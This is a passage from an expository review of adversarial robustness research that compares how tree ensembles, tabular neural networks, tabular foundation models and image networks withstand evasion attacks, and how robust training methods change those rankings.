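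On the other three datasets, the attack succeeded every time against every model. It also succeeded every time against RoBERTa without fine-tuning, which was already a poor classifier.

The original table's caption lists accuracy after the attack, but the table has no such column. Attack success instead measures the share of attempts that moved a row into the class the attacker wanted. If all the attempts started from correctly classified rows, XGBoost's accuracy on credit approval would have dropped from 80% to about 3%, but Kazoom and colleagues don't report that figure.

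These success rates are not enough to rank the families. The decision tree has the lowest rate on credit approval but the highest on forest cover, while fine-tuned RoBERTa goes from the highest to nearly the lowest. Every rate is close to 100%, so only the size of the changes could separate the models, and the results tables don't report it. Sizes would be hard to compare anyway, because the attack weights each column by its SHAP value for the model under attack, which gives every model its own measure of distance.

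On some of the datasets, a successful attack may not be a mistake by the model. Balance-Scale describes weights on a pair of scales, and the label is the side that tips, so moving a weight can change the correct label. In the tic-tac-toe data, changing one square can undo a winning line or produce a board that no game could reach.

Kazoom and colleagues also list older results on the credit approval data, where the families do differ. Agarwal and Ratha's (2021) attack succeeded 32% of the time against a decision tree, about 61% and 62% against two neural networks, and 86% against a linear SVM. The newer attack succeeded 96% of the time against a decision tree on the same dataset, so the tree may have done better in the older results because the attack was weaker or had a smaller budget.

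### A search that obeys the rules

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues built an attack that handles rules like the instalment formula and works on any model that outputs a probability. It turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when a row obeys the rule. For the instalment, the penalty is the gap between the stated amount and the amount the formula gives.

The search starts with many copies of the real row. In each round it recombines them, randomly alters the columns under the attacker's control, and keeps the rows that do best on three goals: a low predicted risk, a small L2 distance and small penalties. This gave the following success rates on loans and on network traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers:

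| Data | Model | Fooled, ignoring the rules | Fooled by a valid row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Neural network | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Credit | Random forest | 61.8% | 41.5% |
| Botnet traffic | Neural network | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic | Random forest | 7.6% | 5.4% |

The forest was much harder to fool than the network on both datasets, the opposite of the ranking on handwritten digits. The two models separated the classes about equally well on clean data, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap.

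Ordinary PGD, which ignores the rules, fooled the botnet network on every row, but none of the altered rows were valid. PGD therefore makes the network look either completely vulnerable or completely safe, depending on whether invalid rows count. Repairing the rows afterwards with a solver didn't help, because the network then classified them correctly.

The forest's advantage is less certain than the table suggests, because a low success rate may mean only that the search hasn't found the adversarial examples. Many small changes to a row leave a forest's predicted probability unchanged, so they give the search no guidance. The success rate also depends on how long the search runs. Against the botnet network, it rose from 13% of rows after 100 rounds to 100% after 1,000.

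### How much networks differ among themselves

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, tested five kinds of deep network for tables on five datasets. Their attack, CAA, first follows the gradient while penalising broken rules, then runs the 2021 search. They attacked no trees, but their results show why "neural networks" is too broad a category to rank. On the botnet data, all five networks with standard training had clean accuracies between 95% and 98%. Under attack, three stayed at 94% or higher, one fell to 41% and one fell to zero.

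With standard training, a network's robustness to attacks that ignored the rules was also unrelated to its robustness to attacks that obeyed them, so an unconstrained test can lead someone to choose the wrong model. The choice of distance is another weak point. Simonetto and colleagues used L2, and explain that nobody had compared the proposed alternatives with each other or checked them against human judgment.

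Attacks on networks have since improved. Nishad and colleagues developed a method for finding a single perturbation that fools a network on many rows, and its success rate was 3 to 48 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's. The method needs a differentiable model, so it can't directly attack tree ensembles.

### Trees and networks under the same attack

The most informative comparison so far is by Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. They ran CAA with an L2 budget of 0.5 on the five networks from *TabularBench*, a random forest, XGBoost, and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The data are the Lending Club loans, web addresses used for phishing, and records of patients in intensive care. (It's hard to see who would attack a forecast of patient survival, but the records come with clear rules.)

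Their "robust accuracy" covers only one class of each dataset: bad loans, phishing addresses and patients who died. It is the share of that class that the model still recognises. These are the percentages before and after the attack:

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
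| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| STG (network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| VIME (network) | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| TabTransformer (network) | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| RLN (network) | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| TabNet (network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |

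Four of the five networks did worse than both tree ensembles, the forest and XGBoost, on the credit data, but four of the five did better than both on the intensive care data. The forest was ahead of XGBoost on credit and phishing but far behind on intensive care, where it had recognised fewer than half the deaths even before the attack. That lower starting point explains only part of the gap, because the forest also kept just 22% of its correct answers there, compared with 44% for XGBoost.

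A measure that covers only one class also depends on the model's decision threshold. A lender who flags more applicants as risky will catch more bad loans, with or without an attack, but will also reject more good customers. A model that flagged everyone would score 100%. Djilani and colleagues report a measure that accounts for false alarms, but only for clean data.

STG came first on all three datasets. It learns to switch off columns it doesn't need, so it may rely mainly on columns the attacker can't change, though nobody tested this explanation. Its lead on intensive care is less certain, because *TabularBench* gives its accuracy under attack as 50.3% instead of 63.6%. The 50.3% may be a copying error, because it is also VIME's figure and the two papers' figures for the other four networks agree closely.

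### Did the trees face a weaker attack?

The gradient-based half of CAA can't run on trees, so XGBoost and the random forest were tested only with its search-based half. This difference could explain why they did better than most networks on the credit data, but not why they did worse on the intensive care data.

The same paper also contains evidence that the search missed many adversarial examples. Djilani and colleagues tested each model on the altered rows they had built against the others. On the credit data, the forest recognised 27.5% of bad loans when the attack was aimed at it, but only 6.5% on the rows built against VIME, which obeyed the same rules and distance limit. The forest's true figure is therefore at most 6.5%. XGBoost fell to 10.2% on the rows built against VIME, so the forest's large lead over XGBoost on credit disappears.

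The 2021 results also came from the search alone, so the forest that was fooled on 41.5% of the loans might have done much worse on examples built against a network.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained on a huge number of artificial tables to make predictions from examples. For example, a bank can give the model a new loan application together with rows from past loans and their outcomes. These past rows are called the context. The model then predicts the new loan's outcome without further training.

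In a test-time attack, the attacker changes only the new row, not the context. Under CAA, TabPFNv2 and TabICL did about as badly as XGBoost. They were slightly worse on credit, 4 to 9 points better on phishing and about 5 points worse on intensive care. They did better than the random forest only on intensive care. All these figures are upper limits, and on phishing they were still falling as the attack got longer. The accuracy of both foundation models more than halved when the search ran for 200 rounds instead of 50.

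The results for TabICL also show why a gradient attack alone isn't enough. On the phishing data, its accuracy was 82.9% under the gradient half of CAA, but fell to 20.2% when the search was added.

Adding context rows had little consistent effect on robustness. TabPFNv2 became slightly more robust on the phishing and intensive care data, but much less robust on the credit data.

Foundation models may also make it easier to attack other models. An attacker who can't see inside a bank's model can build adversarial examples against a foundation model without training a substitute. On the phishing data, examples built against TabPFNv2 reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 97.4% to 53.1%. Examples built against the random forest reduced it only to 63.0%, although those built against TabTransformer reduced it more than either.

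### Corrupted training data is a different problem

For a foundation model, the context serves as training data, and changing it is a separate kind of attack. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested several such changes on TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra. Flipping the labels of the context rows closest on average to all the others lowered accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Replacing each value with its rank within its column lowered accuracy by 8 points for TabPFNv2 and 10 for TabICLv2, but by almost nothing for Mitra, which already converts columns to a similar form.

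They also retrained XGBoost and other ordinary models on the same altered data for comparison. This measures how well each model learns from damaged data. A model could do well on this test and still be easy to fool with a slightly altered loan application.

Lopez-Rincon, Kononova and Tonda (2026), in *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost*, evolved formulas to generate whole datasets that XGBoost can't learn but an SVM can. In one dataset, the target was $-0.000135\cos(x)$, and XGBoost predicted the same value for every input. This happened because a fixed setting in the XGBoost library rejects any split that improves the loss by a millionth or less, and with such small target values, every split is rejected. Rescaling the target solved the problem, and other tree libraries didn't have it. "Adversarial" in the title refers to the datasets, so the result has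 no bearing on how easily an altered input can fool a trained model.

### Does any ranking hold?

No ranking of trees, networks and foundation models holds across these datasets. In two studies of phishing data, including one by Rajhans and Khawarev that used Square Attack, a random forest withstood a search-based attack better than boosted trees did. But both studies used best-effort attacks, and both found the reverse order on another dataset.

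Neural networks may be harder to fool than random forests at malware detection. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues fooled a random forest on 39% of malicious programs with an L2 budget of 0.2. In 2024, *TabularBench* tested five networks on the same collection of programs with a budget of 0.5, and none lost more than two points of accuracy. The studies prepared their models separately and used different attacks, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. The networks' robustness may also depend on the budget. Many of the columns record whether a program uses a certain function, and if those columns run from 0 to 1, changing one of them is a change of size 1, which exceeds an L2 budget of 0.5.

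The two network-traffic studies, Zaro's and *Categorical Robustness Assessment*, also reach different conclusions about whether trees or neural networks are more robust. Yadav and colleagues found that whether kernel machines were more robust than a neural network depended on the dataset.

In *Security evaluation of Deep Neural Networks and Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, Kühlem, Mauthe and colleagues (2024) attacked two boosted-tree models and two deep networks that predicted insurance claims or detected insurance fraud. Both kinds were vulnerable, and changing one or a few columns was often enough. Their summary doesn't rank the two. They conclude that the danger depends on how easily someone could change those columns in practice, so an insurer could make either kind of model harder to attack by verifying the most influential columns.

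## Does robust training change the ranking?

Robust training can reverse the ranking of model families. In 2014, a neural network with standard training misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits when attacked with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees to resist attack. Even with a larger budget of 0.3, no attack could make these trees misclassify more than 12.5% of the digits.

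Most of the comparisons so far used models with standard training, which does not account for adversarial examples, so some of a model family's apparent weakness may come from the training method.

### Training a network on its worst inputs

Adversarial training replaces each training input with the worst perturbed version of it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big) .$$

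Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The inner part finds the perturbation within the attacker's budget that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. One step solves the inner problem exactly for a linear model but not for a large network, so training alternates between attacking the current network and updating its weights on the perturbed examples.

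Goodfellow and colleagues trained on clean images and versions perturbed with the fast gradient sign method, weighting the two equally. With an epsilon of 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network's error on perturbed images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and then to an average of 0.78% after they widened each layer from 240 to 1,600 units and changed the rule for when to stop training. The adversarially trained network still had high confidence on the perturbed images it misclassified, averaging 81.4%.

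The 17.9% is probably too low. Adversarial examples built against the undefended network fooled the hardened one 19.6% of the time, so the one-step attack on the hardened network must have missed some examples that fool it.

### Why one step isn't enough

Training against a one-step attack can produce gradient masking, because the network only has to learn a misleading gradient near each image. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) documents how abruptly this can happen. It trained a WideResNet, a wide convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method and tested it with AutoAttack:

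| L-infinity budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.8% | 74.7% |
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 61.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.9% | 0.0% |

The collapse at 8/255 happened in all three training runs. Clean accuracy gave no hint of it.

In 2018, Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD, a multi-step attack that recomputes the gradient at each step. A misleading gradient at the starting point therefore no longer gives much protection. But each step needs another pass through the network and back, so training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven passes per update instead of one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one.

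One-step training can still work if something prevents the collapse. In the 2025 paper, a network trained with a modified one-step method kept 42.4% accuracy at 8/255, close to the 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack. Wang and colleagues save computation by using one-step attacks on shrunken images for most of the training, then three-step attacks on full-sized images for a short final stage. On ImageNet, using one-step attacks in the final stage too lowered robust accuracy only from 52.5% to 50.6%.

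### How robust are the best networks in 2026?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests hardened image networks with AutoAttack and lowers a score if someone finds a better attack. Its best network on CIFAR-10 dates from 2024 and trained on 300 million synthetic images. A larger figure comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, published in 2025. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to combine . At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the results are:

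| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, standard training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet, Mądry and colleagues (2018) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best on RobustBench | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Vision transformer, Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The 75.0% is an upper limit from AutoAttack alone. Another network on the leaderboard scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack adapted to its design, so the order at the top is uncertain. Wu and colleagues also trained with TRADES, a loss that adds a separate penalty when an attack changes the network's answer. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review and testing tool, cites evidence that TRADES can cause gradient masking under some settings. AutoAttack includes a search that doesn't use gradients, so severe masking would probably have shown up.

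On ImageNet, the usual perturbation budget is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a transformer with 62.1% robust accuracy as the leaderboard's best, but Wang and colleagues had already reported 71.0% in 2024 with a billion-parameter transformer trained on more than a billion web images. Although their model was trained only against L-infinity perturbations, it also beat the earlier L-infinity-trained networks by about 14 percentage points against L2 perturbations and 13 against L1. Robustness can therefore carry over, at least partly, to other distances.

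Only particular training methods have improved robustness. RobustBench lists several published defences that are less than 2% accurate under attack.

### Convolutional networks against transformers

Architecture makes little difference once the training is similar. Wu and colleagues closely followed the training recipe of a leading WideResNet, using 50 million synthetic images. After 2,000 epochs, their transformer had a robust accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 70.7% for the WideResNet, which has three times as many parameters.

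Even that gap of 0.6 points is due to training settings as well as architecture. Wu and colleagues tuned the weight of the TRADES penalty for the transformer, which scored 71.0% with the weight that works best for WideResNets. They also used a different optimiser, the procedure that updates the network's weights. The transformer needed this change, because its clean accuracy was only 75.1% with the WideResNet's usual optimiser. A smaller WideResNet gained only 0.1 points from the same change.

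Training data had a much larger effect. In a shorter run, the same transformer kept 56.9% accuracy under PGD when it trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, and 73.8% when nine out of ten training images were synthetic. Better training also helps. Without extra images, one WideResNet design reached 44.0% robust accuracy on RobustBench in 2018 and 58.0% in 2022.

The transformer that reached 75.0% was larger and trained for 10,000 epochs, longer than any WideResNet in the comparison, so its lead is only weak evidence that transformers are more robust. On ImageNet, the leading robust networks are mostly transformers, but they also differ from their competitors in size and training data.

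### What robustness costs on clean images

Robustness papers usually report a hardened network's clean accuracy without saying what the same design achieves with standard training. Bunzel looked up the missing figure for 184 of the 186 hardened networks on RobustBench. For 90 of them, a published result existed for exactly the same architecture. These are the average losses for those 90:

| Task and budget | Networks | Clean accuracy lost |
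|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, so the loss seems to grow when a model has to make finer distinctions. The standard averages are approximate because the figures come from papers with different training recipes, and they include many older networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under the L-infinity budget average 93.7% clean accuracy, which is close to what ordinary WideResNets achieve but well below the 99.5% of the best standard network.

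### Adversarial boosting made three distances worse

The 2016 benchmark on handwritten 2s and 6s included an attempt to harden boosted trees through adversarial boosting, which attacks the unfinished ensemble before adding each new tree. The greedy search with symbolic prediction changes up to 28 pixels in every training image, and the next tree trains on both the original and altered images. Across 1,000 rounds, this produces more than 11 million adversarial examples.

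The hardened ensemble was slightly more accurate than the standard one, with a test error of 0.20% instead of 0.25%. In L0 distance, it was harder to fool than the RBF-SVM, which had ranked first among the standard models. But in L1, L2 and L-infinity distance, it was easier to fool than the standard ensemble.

The solver couldn't finish on the hardened model, so the distances it found for that model are upper limits. The gain in L0 could therefore be smaller than it looked, but the losses in the other three distances are certain, because the true distances can't exceed these limits.

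Chen and colleagues suggest that the failure occurs partly because each round's adversarial examples affect only later trees, so the fragile trees from the first rounds stay in the model. A network doesn't have this problem, because every update can change all its weights.

The choice of distance was probably more important. The search could change a few pixels by any amount, so the trees learned not to depend on any small group of pixels. Nothing in the training pushed their thresholds away from the data, which would have protected against small changes to many pixels. Andriushchenko and Hein later tried the same kind of training with L-infinity perturbations, and the robust test error for perturbations of up to 0.3 fell from 89.6% to 15.1%. The early trees stayed in that model too, so they can't be the main reason the 2016 version failed.

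### Splits that allow for the attacker

Chen and colleagues changed how each tree chooses its splits. For any threshold, the training examples within epsilon of it are ambiguous, because an attacker could push each of them to either side. A robust split is one that still scores well after the attacker has arranged the ambiguous examples in the most damaging way:

$$\text{robust score} \;=\; \min_{\text{arrangements}} \; S(\text{left}, \text{right}) ,$$

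where $S$ is the ordinary split score. The algorithm then picks the feature and threshold with the highest robust score.

The earlier feature has values of 0.10 and 0.12 in one class and 0.13 and 0.90 in the other, so a threshold of 0.125 separates the classes perfectly. With an epsilon of 0.05, however, the three lowest values are ambiguous. An attacker can push all three to the right of the threshold, which leaves nothing on the left and makes the split useless. A second feature that separates the same examples with a gap of 0.6 has no ambiguous examples and keeps its full score, so robust training chooses it instead.

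With $k$ ambiguous examples there are $2^k$ arrangements, too many to check for every split that training considers. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore check only four per split: the ambiguous examples all stay where they are, all move left, all move right, or all switch sides. This is fast, but it can miss the worst arrangement and so overrate a split.

The method made every model they tested harder to fool, but by very different amounts. An exact attack gave these average L-infinity distances:

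| Model and dataset | Standard distance | Robust distance | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, radar signals | 0.096 | 0.358 | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Single tree, diabetes | 0.060 | 0.203 | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| Boosted trees, 2s and 6s | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Boosted trees, breast cancer | 0.201 | 0.406 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Boosted trees, RNA sequences | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% | 88.0% |

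Robust training can only use the space between the classes in the data. It increased the distance fivefold on the digits with almost no loss of accuracy, but on the RNA data the distance grew by less than 60% and accuracy fell by more than eight points.

### Training on a certified bound

Andriushchenko and Hein built the attacker into the loss of the whole ensemble. Their method trains on the limit that comes from adding up each tree's own worst case. For an ensemble of trees $f_1, \dots, f_T$ and a new tree $f$, this gives

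$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(y\,(F+f)(x+\delta)\big) \;\le\; L\Big( \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} y f_t(x+\delta) \;+\; \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta) \Big) .$$

Here $L$ falls as the score for the correct class rises. The right-hand side is easy to compute because a perturbed input can reach only a few leaves in each tree. Each new tree must lower this value.

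Suppose the worst cases of the existing trees add up to 0.5 for an image. A new split adds 0.3 if a pixel is above the threshold and subtracts 0.3 if it is below, and the pixel is 0.1 above. Standard training would count this as a gain of 0.3. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can push the pixel below the threshold, so robust training counts a loss of 0.3 and gets a total of 0.2. If the pixel were 0.4 above the threshold, the attacker could not push it across, so robust training would count the gain and get a total of 0.8.

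For a fixed threshold, finding the best leaf values is a convex problem. After growing each tree, the algorithm removes splits that don't help, which guarantees that every added tree lowers the bound on the training loss. The algorithm addresses the weakness that Chen and colleagues saw in adversarial boosting, because each new tree is fitted to correct the worst-case output of all the earlier ones. On the digits, nearly all the thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

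Andriushchenko and Hein compared four ways of training boosted trees of depth 4. Each cell gives the clean test error followed by the robust test error, in percent:

| Task and L-infinity budget | Standard | Adversarial examples added | Chen and colleagues | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s and 6s, 0.3 | 0.4 / 89.6 | 2.3 / 15.1 | 0.5 / 6.9 | 0.7 / 3.8 |
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.0 / 27.0 | 0.7 / 13.1 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
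| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 1.7 / 99.8 | 5.5 / 14.1 | 3.1 / 13.2 | 3.6 / 8.0 |
| RNA sequences, 0.025 | 3.4 / 37.6 | 10.9 / 24.8 | 10.2 / 24.2 | 6.9 / 21.3 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 26.6 / 46.8 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
| 100 km/h and roadworks signs, 8/255 | 0.9 / 6.0 | 1.0 / 8.4 | 1.5 / 9.7 | 2.6 / 4.7 |

The certified bound gave the lowest robust error on every task. The robust errors are exact, so a weak attack can't explain the improvement. But the breast-cancer test set is small (137 cases in Chen and colleagues' version), so a difference of 6.5 points is about nine patients.

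On the road signs in the last row, the standard trees were already fairly robust, and two of the three robust training methods made them worse. Robust training therefore does not always improve a model that is already fairly robust.

Robust training helps even ensembles of stumps. On the 2s and 6s, it cut their robust error from 99.9% to 9.1%, while their clean error rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

### Hardened trees against hardened networks

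Andriushchenko and Hein also compared their trees with convolutional networks whose training aimed at provable robustness. They used images because research on robust networks had no established tabular datasets at the time. These are the clean and certified errors of the trees and of the best network in their comparison:

| Task and L-infinity budget | Trees: clean | Trees: certified | Network: clean | Network: certified |
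|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.7% | 12.5% | 1.7% | 8.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 14.2% | 23.2% | 14.5% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.5% | 74.7% | 50.5% | 67.96% |

The trees beat the network tested on Fashion-MNIST, but the network that did best on MNIST and CIFAR-10 has no result there. On those two tasks, the trees trail the best network by 4.4 and 6.7 points, respectively, but beat several others. These gaps are much smaller than the fragility of standard trees would suggest.

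A certified error depends on how easy a model is to check as well as on how robust it is. For the trees on MNIST, the best attack produced an error of 12.5%, which equals the certified bound, so the true error is known. For one of the networks, by Xiao and colleagues, attacks produced an error of only 8.0%, but the certified bound was 19.3%. That network may be more robust than the trees even though its certified error is higher.

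### Robust tree training in 2025

Gerlach and colleagues compared robust tree methods on six tabular datasets in 2025. They included Groot, a method by Vos and Verwer that finds the best robust split at each node without trying every arrangement of the ambiguous examples. They tuned every model, including the standard ones, for both clean and robust accuracy, and checked robustness with an exact solver. These are median accuracies before and after the attack on three of the datasets:

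| Method | Payment fraud | Malware prediction | Radar signals | Training time, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forest | 77% → 10% | 58% → 41% | 92% → 83% | 0.3 s |
| Standard boosted trees | 76% → 3% | 56% → 45% | 85% → 80% | 2.2 s |
| Groot forest | 77% → 76% | 59% → 58% | 94% → 92% | 2.5 s |
| Forest, Chen and colleagues' splits | 76% → 73% | 60% → 57% | 94% → 88% | 2.2 s |
| Boosted trees, Chen and colleagues' splits | 74% → 41% | 59% → 46% | 91% → 80% | 3.1 s |
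| Boosted stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein | 78% → 78% | 60% → 60% | 92% → 90% | 2,823 s |

Groot and the robust stumps did best, but the stumps took about a thousand times as long as Groot to train on the fraud data. Training time for Andriushchenko and Hein's method can grow with the square of the number of training examples, whereas XGBoost's grows only slightly faster than linearly. However, Groot's forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train.

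The striking fraud results need careful interpretation. The attack budget was only 0.00015, which Gerlach and colleagues chose so that an attack would succeed on about a tenth of the inputs that a standard forest classified correctly. The fall from 77% to 10% is far larger than that, and they don't explain the difference. They also warn that a model can look robust by nearly always predicting the most common class. The stumps have the same accuracy with and without an attack, which would fit that behaviour.

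Robust training made little difference on the other three datasets. On the Adult income data, the standard forest's accuracy fell only from 85% to 84% under attack. On the wine data, its accuracy under attack was 86%, the same as Groot's.

### Is it the training or the family?

On handwritten digits, training affects robustness more than the model family does. Robust training lowered the robust error of boosted trees by 86 percentage points on the 2s and 6s. On all ten digits, robustly trained trees and the best certified network differ by less than five points. Adversarial training also made kernel machines much more robust. Tree ensembles are therefore fragile on these images mostly because of how standard training places the thresholds.

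Some limits on robustness depend on the data. On the RNA sequences, robust stumps and robust trees had robust errors of 22.4% and 21.3%, and the other two hardening methods left the trees at about 24% to 25%. Since such different methods gave similar results, the classes probably lie too close together for the perturbation budget.

Model family matters most when it limits what a model can represent. Even with robust training, a linear model has only one flat boundary. Trees that split on single pixels have a different limit with photographs. Andriushchenko and Hein's robustly trained trees correctly classify only 41.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Their robust accuracy was 25.3%, compared with 73.7% for the best network on RobustBench.

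That network's figure is an estimate from attacks, but networks also lead on proven robust accuracy. One small convolutional network on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2% at the same budget, though its clean accuracy is only 44.7%, barely better than the trees'. Most of the networks' large lead on photographs therefore comes from adversarial training without a guarantee, and nobody has found an equally effective method for trees.
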